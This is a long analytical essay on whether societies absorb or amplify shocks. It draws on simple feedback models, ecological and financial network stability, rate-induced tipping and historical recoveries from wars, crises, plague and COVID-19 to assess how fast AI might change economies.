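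When something is already growing, "no change" can mean that its level stays the same or that its growth rate does. If a quantity has been doubling every year, continued growth at that rate would make it 32 times as large after five years. Someone who forecasts no change therefore has to say which they mean.

Cautious forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been badly wrong. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters underestimated how quickly language models would improve on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters underestimated this progress more than others did, perhaps because they tend to start from base rates. But the forecasters also overestimated how much climate technology would improve, so more caution would have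 helped them there.

### Predicting that society will absorb the shock

Someone who believes that nobody can predict complex societies decades ahead also can't rely on the claim that society will damp the shock of a new technology, because that claim is itself a long-range prediction. To make it, a forecaster has to know that people's reactions will work against the change without overshooting, and that they will keep doing so for decades while the technology alters people's habits and interests.

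A forecaster who doesn't know which way people will react to a disturbance should expect it, on average, to grow. Take the earlier example of a shock of 8 units, and suppose that *k*, the strength and direction of people's reactions, is equally likely to be −0.5 or +0.5. After three rounds the deviation is either 1 or 27, which gives an average of 14. The average *k* is zero, but the deviation would stay at 8 only if *k* were actually zero in each round.

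Unpredictability could slow change more directly, by making people hesitate. A manager who can't tell which AI system will be best next year may put off reorganising her firm around one. But the effect depends on how managers respond to uncertainty. Another might buy a system early because he can't tell how far ahead his rivals will get.

A defender of the argument can answer that some averages of a society's future are predictable even though the details are not, as with Twitter cascades. She then has to name an average that will hold steady for decades and show that change would therefore be slow in the sense people care about. A steady average doesn't guarantee this, since economic growth could stay at 2 percent a year while a third of workers had to change occupation.

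She would also need a reason to think the average will stay steady under this technology. A technology that reaches most workplaces at about the same time affects many people in the same way, so its effects may not cancel out as unrelated surprises do.

If the defender can show all this, she has a good argument for slow change, but it depends on a steady record and a reason to think the record will continue, not on the unpredictability of the details. Such records can mislead. In 1750, living standards in England had changed slowly for centuries, which would have supported a forecast of little change that later proved badly wrong.

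## Do connected systems damp shocks or amplify them?

Whether a society absorbs a disturbance depends on how people react to it and on whether it stops. The earlier formula followed a single disturbance, but one more term gives a one-line model that also covers disturbances that continue. In each period, the deviation of a quantity such as unemployment from its usual level follows the rule

new deviation = *a* × old deviation + any new push.

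Here *a* equals 1 + *k* from earlier, the share of the deviation that remains after people have reacted. Reactions damp the deviation if *a* is between 0 and 1 and amplify it if *a* is above 1.

### A push that stops and a push that continues

With *a* = 0.8, a single push of 1 shrinks to 0.8, then 0.64, and after ten periods to about 0.11. But if a push of 1 arrives every period, the deviation goes 1, 1.8, 2.44 and levels off near 5, where the fifth that reactions remove each period equals the new push. Reactions are as strong as before, but the quantity doesn't return to its old level while the pushes last. With *a* = 1.1, even a single push grows, reaching about 2.6 after ten periods.

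Damping a brief shock is therefore different from resisting a lasting one. A technology that people keep using is closer to a lasting shock, because it pushes on the system in every period, like a window left open all winter.

The strength of damping also affects how long a society takes to settle at its new level:

| *a* | Time for a single push to halve | Level that repeated pushes of 1 approach | Deviation after ten pushes |
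|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 period | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 periods | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 periods | 20 | 8.0 |

The strongly damped system in the top row moves a short distance and settles quickly. After ten periods, the weakly damped one in the bottom row is less than halfway to its final position, but it has already moved four times as far as the strongly damped one. So a society that is still changing gradually decades after an invention may be weakly damped, with much of the change still to come.

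If the push grows, damping doesn't hold the deviation at a fixed level. Suppose the push gets 10 percent larger each period, as it might if a technology kept improving. With *a* = 0.8, the deviation eventually grows by 10 percent a period too, staying at about 3.7 times the latest push. Stronger damping would lower that multiple but not the growth rate.

Like *k*, *a* is rarely fixed in a real society. People may ignore a small rise in unemployment but overthrow the government after a large one, so *a* depends on the size of the deviation. It also depends on how people and firms are connected, because it combines the reactions of millions of them to one another.

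### Does complexity make a system more stable?

Ecologists used to suspect that complexity makes systems more stable, because complex ecosystems such as rainforests and coral reefs are common and seem to last. In 1972 Robert May showed that greater complexity makes systems with random connections less likely to be stable.

May imagined *n* species, each of which would return to its usual numbers after a disturbance if it lived alone. He set the speed of this return to 1. He then connected the species at random. Each one affects any other with probability *C*, called the connectance, and the effects are equally likely to be helpful or harmful. Their typical strength is σ. When *n* is large, the whole system almost certainly recovers from a small disturbance if

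σ × √(*nC*) < 1,

and almost certainly doesn't if the left side is more than 1.

The square root comes from partial cancellation. Each species is affected by about *nC* others, some positively and some negatively, so the typical size of the total effect grows with the square root of their number. Once that total outweighs a species' own tendency to return to normal, a disturbance can spread and grow.

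With a connectance of 0.1, a system of 100 parts is stable up to an interaction strength of about 0.32, and a system of 1,000 parts up to 0.10. At a strength of 0.2, only the smaller system is stable, although each part behaves the same way in both.

Connected systems are more likely to be stable when their links are grouped. In one of May's examples, a system of 12 species with 15 percent of the possible links was almost never stable. When the same number of links joined species only within three separate groups of four, the system was stable 35 percent of the time.

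May's result would contradict the argument from complexity if it applied to societies, because adding people and connections would make them worse at absorbing shocks. But real networks are not random, as his systems were. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, examined 116 food webs from seas, fresh water and land. Stability was unrelated to the number of species or to connectance, the share of possible links that exist. May's combined measure explained only 4 percent of the differences in stability between webs.

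To find out what protected the real food webs, the researchers rearranged the links on a computer and removed one feature at a time. The most important feature was that most links were weak and a few were very strong. When link strengths followed a bell curve instead, complexity predicted instability well, with an R² of 0.64. The relation between a predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator also protected the webs. Without that relation, the R² was 0.2.

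The kind of link matters as well. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, extended May's mathematics and found that links between predators and prey make a system more stable, while links between competitors or between species that help each other make it less stable. When hares multiply, lynx have more food and multiply too, and then eat more hares. But when bees decline, fewer flowers are pollinated, which leaves less food for the bees. Societies contain both links that damp shocks and links that amplify them. A shortage of wheat raises its price, which leads people to buy less wheat. But when a factory closes, the shops nearby lose customers and lay off staff, who then spend less in other shops.

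Ecologists have not settled which features protect food webs from disturbances. Allesina and Tang proved that many weak links make predator–prey networks less likely to be stable, which is hard to reconcile with what Jacquet and colleagues found. The food webs in Jacquet's 2016 study also came from models that assume each web is in balance, and the test covers only small disturbances.

Another limitation, which matters more for societies, is that only food webs that had survived could be sampled, and these may be unusually stable. A country's existing institutions have also survived its past shocks, which is some reason to expect them to survive similar ones. But a new technology creates connections that those shocks didn't test. For example, if many banks start using the same AI system to judge loans, they will share its mistakes, and earlier recessions didn't test how banks cope with that.

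### Why the same links can absorb a small loss and spread a large one

Economists have disagreed about whether banks are safer when they lend to many other banks. Some argued that wide lending divides a loss into harmless pieces, and others that it spreads the trouble from bank to bank. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that either can happen, depending on the size of the loss.

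In their model, banks of equal size owe one another money and also owe money to outsiders, such as depositors, whom they must pay first. One bank then suffers a loss. If the banks owe one another enough, and a failing bank can't raise money by selling its unfinished projects, the critical size of the loss is

number of banks × spare money per bank,

where spare money is what a bank has left after paying the outsiders.

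Suppose there are 20 banks with 5 million each to spare, so the critical loss is 100 million. The number of banks that fail depends on how they lend to one another:

| Pattern of lending | Failures after a loss of 80 million | Failures after a loss of 120 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank owes money equally to all the others | 1 | 20 |
| Each bank owes money only to the next, in a ring | 15 | 20 |
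| Two separate groups of ten, with equal lending inside each | 10 | 10 |

When every bank lends to every other, a bank that loses 80 million covers 5 million itself and passes on the remaining 75 million. The other 19 banks lose about 4 million each, which they can afford. If the first bank loses 120 million, the others lose about 6 million each, which is more than they can afford, so they all fail. In the ring, when the first bank loses 80 million, the whole 75 million falls on one neighbour, which covers 5 million and passes on 70 million, and so on until the loss runs out. Separate groups do worse than the fully connected system when the loss is 80 million, but much better when it is 120 million, because the depositors of the failing group bear the rest of the loss and the other ten banks carry on.

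Several losses at once can add up to a large one. The fully connected system can survive one bank losing 60 million, but it fails if two banks each lose that much, just as it does if one bank loses 120 million. This matters for a technology that reaches many firms in the same few years, because the firms that would usually help a struggling firm may be in trouble too.

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had earlier suggested that such networks are "robust-yet-fragile". A regulator who watched the fully connected banks absorb dozens of losses below 100 million over several decades would have no evidence about a loss of 120 million, but might still conclude that the banks could absorb a loss of any size.

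The result depends partly on how debt works. A bank with a small shortfall fails, while one with a small surplus just keeps it, so good and bad luck don't cancel out. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast this with models of supply chains in which firms pass on gains and losses in proportion. In those models, the effect of shocks depends on whether a few firms supply everyone else, not on the overall density of links. The banking model doesn't include banks' ability to stop lending when they see trouble coming, or governments' ability to rescue them.

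### Cascades that are rare and very large

Some disturbances spread because people copy one another. Watts (2002) modelled this in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*. In his model, people adopt something, such as a fashion or a product, once a certain fraction of their contacts have adopted it. They see only their contacts, unlike Granovetter's rioters, who could see the whole square.

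Suppose everyone's threshold is 18 percent. A single adopter will convert a person with five contacts, because one is 20 percent of five, but not a person with six, because one is less than 17 percent of six. *Local cascades induced global contagion*, a later study of online adoption, explains that Watts called people "vulnerable" if one contact is enough to convert them and "stable" if they need more.

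One adopter can convert almost everyone if vulnerable people form a large connected cluster. The cluster adopts, and stable people then see several adopters among their contacts and follow. Adoption can't spread far if people have very few contacts, because the network breaks into small separate groups. It also stalls if they have many, because hardly anyone is vulnerable. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, gives a rough rule that large cascades are possible only while the threshold is below 1 divided by the average number of contacts. With a threshold of 18 percent, they end once people average more than about 5.6 contacts. Above that number, extra connections protect the network from large cascades, whereas in May's random systems they make it less stable.

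Near that limit, most disturbances die out. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) describes simulated networks of 10,000 people in which one randomly chosen adopter converted everyone only a small percentage of the time. Large cascades also occurred in some networks where the usual theory predicted none.

Rare cascades make it hard to judge a system from its record. If 2 percent of disturbances spread through a whole society and the rest fade, there is about a 55 percent chance that 30 in a row will fade. Someone who had studied those 30 would have what looks like good evidence that the society damps shocks, but the next disturbance would still have a 2 percent chance of spreading through all of it.

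The model probably fits fads better than major technologies. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) points out that in real data, adoption often becomes widespread without a sudden cascade from one person. Some people adopt on their own, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, and start many small local cascades that eventually join up. The model also leaves out how long a person takes to adopt after reaching the threshold, so it can show that nearly everyone will adopt but not whether this takes a month or thirty years.

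### When speed is the problem

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state instead of returning to the old one. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguished three ways to cross one. Outside conditions can shift until the old state is no longer stable, as when someone piles books on a shelf until it gives way. A random disturbance can knock a system out of a state that is still stable. Or conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up, which they call rate-dependent tipping and others call rate-induced.

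The one-line model can illustrate tipping caused by speed. Suppose the skills that employers want shift by a certain amount each year, and the deviation measures how far workers' skills lag behind. With *a* = 0.8, the lag settles at five times the yearly shift. Suppose also that the system breaks when the lag reaches 4, perhaps because so many people are out of work that towns lose their schools and retraining becomes harder. If the shift is 0.7 a year, the lag never exceeds 3.5, so the system survives even if the skills that employers want eventually change beyond recognition. A shift of 1 a year breaks it in the eighth year.

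Ashwin and colleagues' standard example shows this more sharply. The state of the system is *x*, and an outside condition λ rises at a steady rate *r*:

*x*′ = (*x* + λ)² − μ,  λ′ = *r*,

where a dash means the rate of change and μ is a fixed positive number. What matters is the system's position relative to the moving condition, so let *y* = *x* + λ. Adding the two equations gives

*y*′ = *y*² − μ + *r*.

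The system keeps up if *y* can stay constant, which requires *y*² = μ − *r*. A square can't be negative, so this is possible only when *r* is at most μ.

When μ = 1 and the outside condition is constant, *y* rests at −1 and returns there after any disturbance that leaves it below +1. If the condition rises at a rate of 0.75, *y* rests at −0.5 and can return only from below +0.5. The system can then recover from upward disturbances only half as large, but it can keep up with the condition no matter how far the condition rises. At any rate above 1 there is no resting state, and *y* eventually grows without limit.

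Failure can take a long time to show. Suppose *y* starts at −1. If the rate is 1.25, *y* passes +1 after about 4.4 units of time, and from there it can't recover even if the outside condition stops changing. If the rate is 1.01, this takes about 29 units. The system spends most of that time near zero, barely moving, and an observer could easily think it was coping. (Slowing down before *y* reaches +1 can still save it.)

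The fastest rate the system can survive also depends on where it starts. If an earlier disturbance has already pushed *y* to +0.5, that rate is 0.75 instead of 1. A society still dealing with one upheaval may therefore be unable to keep up with a change it could otherwise have followed.

An occupation can lose many of its jobs without layoffs if the loss is slow enough. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of the people in an occupation retire each year. An occupation that shrinks by 2 percent a year can therefore lose 45 percent of its jobs in 30 years without layoffs, as long as employers leave some vacancies unfilled. If it loses 20 percent of its jobs in a single year, employers have to lay off most of the people affected. The sudden loss is less than half as large but does more damage, especially in a town where the laid-off workers were the shops' main customers.

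This is a reason to doubt that a powerful technology will change societies slowly just because they adapt slowly. If conditions change within a few years and people need decades to adjust, people fall further behind, and falling far enough behind may cause an abrupt change.

A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that the equations take the rate *r* as given, but people choose whether to use a technology. Firms that can't reorganise quickly will adopt it slowly, so slow adjustment may keep *r* low. This reply is strongest when the people who adopt a technology also have to adjust to it. If a firm can replace employees with software in a month, and those employees then need three years of training, the time they need gives the firm no reason to wait.

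Ashwin and colleagues applied their equations to a simple model of the global climate. To apply them to a society, someone would have to estimate how fast it recovers and how far behind it can fall before something breaks, since the equations don't supply those numbers.

### Does AI exceed the speed at which an economy can adapt?

Nardo (2023) argued, in the AI Alignment Forum post *Excessive AI growth-rate yields little socio-economic benefit*, that AI developers should slow down because the economy takes years to adjust. Nardo starts from nearly the same premise as the argument from complexity to slow change, that the economy is a complex adaptive system. It responds to outside changes by working back towards equilibrium, through prices, investment and people moving between jobs.

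According to Nardo, an economy needs 5 to 10 years to absorb a technology like the first version of ChatGPT, and faster progress brings no extra benefits but adds risks such as unemployment. OpenAI released GPT-4 only a few months after that first version. Nardo proposed capping the growth of the computing power used to train the largest models at 58 percent a year, which would have delayed GPT-4 until March 2029.

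The estimate of 5 to 10 years is based on a list of rough durations. Students spend 3 to 6 years at university, employees change jobs every 5 to 10 years, and large government projects take 2 to 10 years. Nardo calls this a "rough intuition". But some change can happen sooner. If people change jobs every 5 to 10 years on average, roughly 10 to 20 percent change jobs in any one year, and some of them can move to new kinds of work right away.

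Readers of the post objected that each new model doesn't need its own adjustment period. A company that starts using AI late can skip the older versions, much as some developing countries went straight to mobile phones without building many landlines. GPT-4's effects would then occur over the same years as its predecessor's, and releasing it early might save firms from investing in tools they would soon replace. One commenter guessed that the first ChatGPT would eventually move about 10 percent of labour to different work, and GPT-4 a further 4 percent, but gave no source for either figure.

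Others challenged the claim that faster progress has no benefits. A programmer with a better tool can work faster immediately, whether or not the economy has reached equilibrium. The objections show that Nardo had no good way to tell where the speed limit is, or whether AI had passed it in 2023. They don't refute the idea of a limit, and one of the critics accepted that some limit exists.

### Small disruptions that add up

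In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes another way AI could overwhelm a society's ability to recover. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions until a further event, which might once have been manageable, causes a collapse from which people can't recover. Much of the writing on AI and human extinction instead concerns a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

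Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems make one another worse. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. She also links the economy, politics and the military, so trouble in one can spread to the others.

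Small disruptions don't automatically build up to a collapse. If each year disruptions add 1 unit of damage and people repair a fifth of the existing damage (the one-line model with *a* = 0.8), the damage never exceeds 5 units. The society then collapses only if 5 units of damage leave it weak enough for one more shock to make it collapse, if the disruptions grow, or if they reduce people's ability to make repairs.

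Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is most plausible when disruptions weaken people's ability to repair damage. Fake videos, or surveillance that frightens journalists, could make it harder for voters to learn which problems are real. If the share of damage that people repair each year falls from 20 percent to 5 percent, the same disruptions push total damage towards 20 instead of 5. But disruptions can also improve repair. A wave of fraud may lead banks to introduce better checks, so that the next wave does less harm. The outcome depends on which of these effects is stronger. Kasirzadeh presents her scenario as a thought experiment and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

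On this account, change could look slow for decades and then become very fast. The level of damage would be a poor warning, because it might rise only a little each year. Slower recovery would be a better one. If the share of remaining damage repaired each year falls from 20 to 5 percent, the time needed to repair half the damage from a single shock rises from about 3 years to more than 13.

Climate scientists have looked for a similar sign by checking whether a system's fluctuations become more correlated over time, which should happen when it recovers more slowly. According to Ashwin and colleagues, others have questioned the reliability of this method, partly because a random disturbance can tip a system that showed no sign of weakness. For whole societies, the most direct evidence is how long people took to recover from wars, epidemics and other disasters.

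## Did societies return to their old path after great shocks?

Wars, financial crises and epidemics offer a rough test of the claim that societies damp shocks. If the claim is true, a quantity such as national output should return to its earlier path after a disaster disrupts it, and we should be able to measure from the records how long this took. Some quantities did return, often within about twenty years. Others didn't, including national output after many banking crises, even though these crises destroy no buildings.

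### Bombed cities in Japan

American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities, killed about 300,000 people and left 40 percent of the inhabitants homeless. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), the economists Davis and Weinstein followed 303 cities from 1925 to 1965. They compared the bombed cities with the roughly 80 percent that had escaped almost untouched.

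They measured each city's share of Japan's population and asked what fraction of a wartime loss remained years later. This fraction is the *a* of the one-line model, over a longer period. To estimate it, they compared each city's growth after 1947 with its growth between 1940 and 1947. Wartime growth also depended on things other than bombing, so they used only the part predicted by deaths and destroyed buildings.

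After allowing for how fast each city had grown before the war, they found that the typical bombed city had regained about three quarters of its lost share by 1960 and all of it by 1965. If the recovery was steady, *a* was about 0.9 per year, and half the loss disappeared in about six years. The estimate for 1965 is imprecise, though, and the data would also fit bombed cities never regaining a quarter of their lost share.

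Most of the people missing from these cities in 1947 had fled and could go home. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a harder test, because the atomic bombs killed about 21 percent of Hiroshima's population and 8.5 percent of Nagasaki's. Many Japanese also feared radiation and discriminated against survivors. Both cities still returned to their prewar growth trends, although Hiroshima took a little longer than most cities.

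Government money explains little of this. The populations of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55 to 96 percent from 1947 to 1960, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. Davis and Weinstein credit geography, since bombs don't remove a harbour, a river or a plain. They later studied 114 cities and found that a city typically regained even the specific industries it had before. Geography seems a weaker explanation for that, because a plain suits many industries. Surviving skills and business contacts probably helped.

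These results concern the relative sizes of cities. Every city could regain its share of the population even if the country became much poorer or was governed quite differently. Japan lost its empire, adopted a new constitution and redistributed much of its farmland within a few years of the war.

### Bombed districts in Vietnam

Vietnam was far poorer than Japan, and the bombing was heavier. The United States dropped at least three times the weight of bombs on Indochina that it had dropped in all of the Second World War. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, used American military records to count the bombs, missiles and rockets that fell on 584 districts. About 70 percent fell on a tenth of the districts.

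A simple comparison of these districts could be misleading because commanders may have bombed places that were already poorer. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam, to predict how heavily it was bombed. Some of the heaviest fighting took place near that line, and foreign powers chose it in 1954 for reasons largely unrelated to local economic prospects.

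By this method, an average amount of bombing raised a district's poverty rate in 1999 by less than one percentage point, when the national rate was about 41 percent. The plausible range is from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. Miguel and Roland also found no lasting harm to literacy, population density or access to electricity. They couldn't date the recovery, because few local records survive from the 1970s and 1980s. Heavily bombed provinces still seemed somewhat poorer in 1992–93, but their consumption then grew faster, and the gap was gone by 2002.

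The Vietnamese government did help, investing about 50 percent more per person in 1985 in the more heavily bombed half of the provinces than in the rest. Such transfers narrow the gap between districts partly by spreading the loss, so the bombing may still have left the country as a whole poorer. Income per person in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, but Miguel and Roland call that comparison speculative because the two countries also differed in many other ways.

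In other places the damage lasted. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) argues that bombing in the same war held back economic growth and the move out of farming in Laos, which is still one of the world's poorest countries. Many of the small bombs dropped there never exploded and still make some farmland dangerous. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that the populations of bombed West German cities recovered much as they had in Japan, but those of bombed East German cities did not. Both had faced the same air forces, but they had different governments and economic systems after the war.

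### Economies that stayed smaller

*Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) found that output lost in financial crises, and in some political ones, mostly stays lost. Economists had thought of a recession as a temporary dip below a country's long-term trend. *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) summarised the losses across 190 countries. Output stayed about 5 percent lower after a balance of payments crisis (when a country can't pay for its imports or foreign debts), 10 percent lower after a banking crisis, and 15 percent lower after both at once.

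The growth rate usually recovers, which makes the lost output easy to miss. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year will be about 22 percent larger after ten years. If a banking crisis first removes 10 percent of its output and growth then returns to 2 percent, it will be only about 10 percent larger than before the crisis. In this case, *a* in the one-line model is 1, so people's reactions neither shrink nor enlarge the deviation.

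Few countries have records long enough to distinguish very slow damping from none, so it is hard to establish whether *a* is exactly 1 or only close to it. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, reviews decades of inconclusive argument about this. Some of the studies it discusses found that the United States regains most of the output it loses in a recession, but the same methods found little sign of this elsewhere. The difference between very slow damping and none hardly matters to someone planning the next ten years.

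Teulings and Zubanov, in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, used a different method because they thought the usual statistical models could exaggerate how long losses last. They estimated the loss directly for each year after a crisis, using data on 99 countries. They again found that an average banking crisis lowered output by about 10 percent, with little sign of recovery.

A reader of the political scientist Chris Blattman's blog objected that if a country's boom rested on bad loans, its output before the crisis was never sustainable, so its losses shouldn't be measured against the old trend. Cerra and Saxena reply that countries don't typically grow unusually fast before a crisis. Chen, Mrkaic and Nabar (2019), in *The Global Economic Recovery 10 Years After the 2008 Financial Crisis*, found persistent losses even in countries that had no banking crisis of their own, and they identified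 weak investment as an important cause.

Civil wars may be different, but the evidence conflicts. Cerra and Saxena found that output partly rebounded after them. Blattman thought this made sense because rebuilding is profitable once the fighting stops. He also pointed out that the loss was about three times as deep, and lasted, when a country with a civil war also became more authoritarian. But according to a published comment on *Growth Dynamics*, Cerra and Saxena recorded the civil wars incorrectly. With the records corrected, the average civil war reduced output by 18 percent, more than any other kind of crisis they studied.

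### Wages after the Black Death

From 1347 to 1352, plague killed roughly a third to a half of all Europeans. It left fields, tools and buildings intact, so the survivors had more land each and landlords had to compete for workers. In 1351 the English Parliament passed a law to hold wages at their earlier level. The law failed, and over the following century the purchasing power of an English labourer's wage roughly doubled.

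The plague kept returning, and England's population didn't regain its earlier size until the seventeenth century. As the population grew, labour became cheaper and wages lost most of what they had gained, so by about 1600 a labourer was little better off than his ancestors before the plague. A historian could call this return towards the old level damping, but it took around 250 years, and several generations lived in a different economy in the meantime.

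Institutions also changed, but in opposite directions in different parts of Europe. Serfdom had largely disappeared from England by 1500, while landlords in much of eastern Europe later bound peasants more tightly to the land. Historians disagree about how much the plague contributed to either change. The contrast suggests that the size of a shock is a poor predictor of the institutions that follow, and that those institutions also depend on who has the power to take advantage of the shock.

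### What came back after COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted many parts of life at once, so we can compare how different quantities changed after the same shock. American unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to nearly 15 percent in April, and was back at 3.5 percent by July 2022. Worldwide air travel fell by about two thirds in 2020 and passed its 2019 level in 2024. National output had returned to roughly its expected path in the United States by 2023, but remained well below it in many poorer countries.

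Working from home didn't return to its old level. Americans worked about 7 percent of paid days at home in 2019 and about 60 percent in the spring of 2020. The share then fell, but it levelled off at a little over a quarter in 2023 and stayed near there through 2025. That is about four times the 2019 share, so looking only at the fall from 60 percent would overstate how far society returned to its old path.

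The technology for remote work was mostly available before 2020. Video calls were cheap, but a worker who stayed at home while everyone else met in the office missed things, and a firm had little reason to reorganise for a few such people. The pandemic made millions of people try remote work at the same time. They bought desks, learned the software and found out which tasks they could do at home, and they kept that knowledge when the offices reopened. Some then moved further from work, which made a full return harder.

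### Why some quantities returned and others didn't

| Quantity | Return to the old path | What survived or changed | Outside help | Did the shock end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size of Japanese cities | In 15 to 20 years | Skills and locations survived | Little | Yes |
| Relative living standards in Vietnamese districts | Within 27 years of the war's end | A strong central government survived | A lot | Mostly |
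| National output after banking crises | Little or none after a decade | Firms invested less | Varied | Usually |
| English wages after the Black Death | After about 250 years | Labour became scarce | None | No, plague returned |
| American unemployment after COVID-19 | In just over two years | Most firms and skills survived | A lot | Largely |
| Working from home | None by 2025 | People gained new knowledge and habits | Little | Largely |

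Recovery seems most likely when a shock destroys things that people still know how to replace and still want in the same place. Outside help doesn't always matter as much, since Japanese cities regained their relative size with little of it. The end of the shock doesn't ensure recovery either. After a banking crisis ends, a worker who spent her twenties unemployed can't recover the experience she missed, nor can a firm that cancelled its research recover the lost discoveries.

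Part of the difference comes from what researchers measured. The bombing studies compare places within one country, so they can't detect a loss that all those places share. Cerra and Saxena compare whole countries with their own earlier trends, which is a stricter test. But some countries recovered even by that measure. Miguel and Roland cite work by the political scientists Organski and Kugler, who found that the economic effects of the two world wars tended to fade after 15 to 20 years.

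### The countries missing from the data

Researchers can measure a recovery only where someone kept records before and after the disaster. Miguel and Roland point out that countries that recovered well, such as Japan, Germany and Vietnam, are more likely to collect good statistics, while those whose institutions collapsed, such as Somalia, often have none. Suppose six of ten countries recover from a war and all six keep records, but only one of the other four does. A researcher would find that six of seven countries recovered, or 86 percent, when the true figure is 60 percent.

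### Why a bomb is a poor guide to an invention

Even a complete record of disasters would say little about how societies respond to a technology that stays and keeps improving. Miguel and Roland's own theory illustrates the difference. They start from a standard model in which a district's output is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α),

where *K* is its capital (buildings and machines), *L* is its labour, and *A* measures how much people can produce with a given amount of both. The exponent α, which is often about one third, measures how much capital matters.

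A bomb reduces *K*. If it destroys half the capital, output falls by about 21 percent. The remaining capital earns more because it is scarcer, so investors rebuild until output returns to its old level. An invention raises *A*. If *A* rises by 20 percent, output rises by 20 percent at once. Capital again earns more, so investors add to it until output is about 31 percent above its old level. Investors' response to higher returns therefore reverses the bomb's damage but adds to the invention's effect.

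Davis and Weinstein also collected regional population figures for Japan going back thousands of years. The five largest regions held 18 percent of the population in 1872, as Japan began to industrialise, 25 percent in 1920 and 41 percent in 1998. Most of the regions that were crowded before industrialisation are still crowded, but the gap between them and the rest widened greatly. Industry changed where the Japanese live far more permanently than the bombing did, although the change took more than a century.

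## How fast did earlier technologies transform economies?

Industrialization took more than a century to change where people in Japan live. Economists who expect new technologies to change economies slowly more often cite the electrification of American factories. It began in the 1880s and did not raise productivity sharply until the 1920s, although other changes took a few years.

### Electric motors in American factories

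In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used the history of electricity to explain why measured productivity was growing slowly even though computers and other inventions were improving rapidly. He thought someone in 1900 could have been just as puzzled by the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity.

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how this arrangement restricted factory owners. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

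Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. At first, owners who bought motors put them where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. Replacing steam engines this way saved little money, because fuel usually made up 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of the goods. Even halving the fuel bill would have cut costs by 1.5 percent at most.

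In the 1890s, some owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft, which typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and use overhead cranes where the shafts had been. In 1901, a professor named F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. (These owners had chosen to switch, so others might have gained less.)

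The table's figure for the electric share in 1919 comes from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), and the other figures come from Devine.

| Year | Electric share of power capacity for factory machinery | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

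By 1919, electric motors provided more than half the power in American factories, but output per hour had risen by only 28 percent in twenty years. It rose by 72 percent in the next ten. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, so a boom in one industry can't explain the surge. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown very fast in the 1910s.

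They attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose an old steam factory costs $80 per item to run. A new electric factory would cost $60 per item to run, plus $30 per item to pay for the building and machines. The owner keeps the old factory because $80 is less than $90. When it wears out, he builds an electric one, because a new steam factory would cost $110 per item. If factories last forty years and wear out at an even rate, owners replace only a quarter of them in the first ten years.

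Electricity from utilities was also expensive until its real price fell substantially between about 1914 and 1917. In the 1920s, firms invested heavily in new plants, many of them single-storey buildings that suited the new layouts. Labour had become more expensive too, because war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright think higher wages led firms to use labour better, which would mean electricity was not the only cause of the productivity surge.

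Electrification was slow because owners kept their old factories for a while. People's reactions didn't counteract the change, since owners had little reason to go back once they had rebuilt their factories around electric motors.

### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning a factory uses labour and money before it raises output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this makes productivity statistics misleading. A technology with many uses requires complementary investments, such as new processes, new products and training. National accounts count a new machine as an investment but measure these complementary investments poorly.

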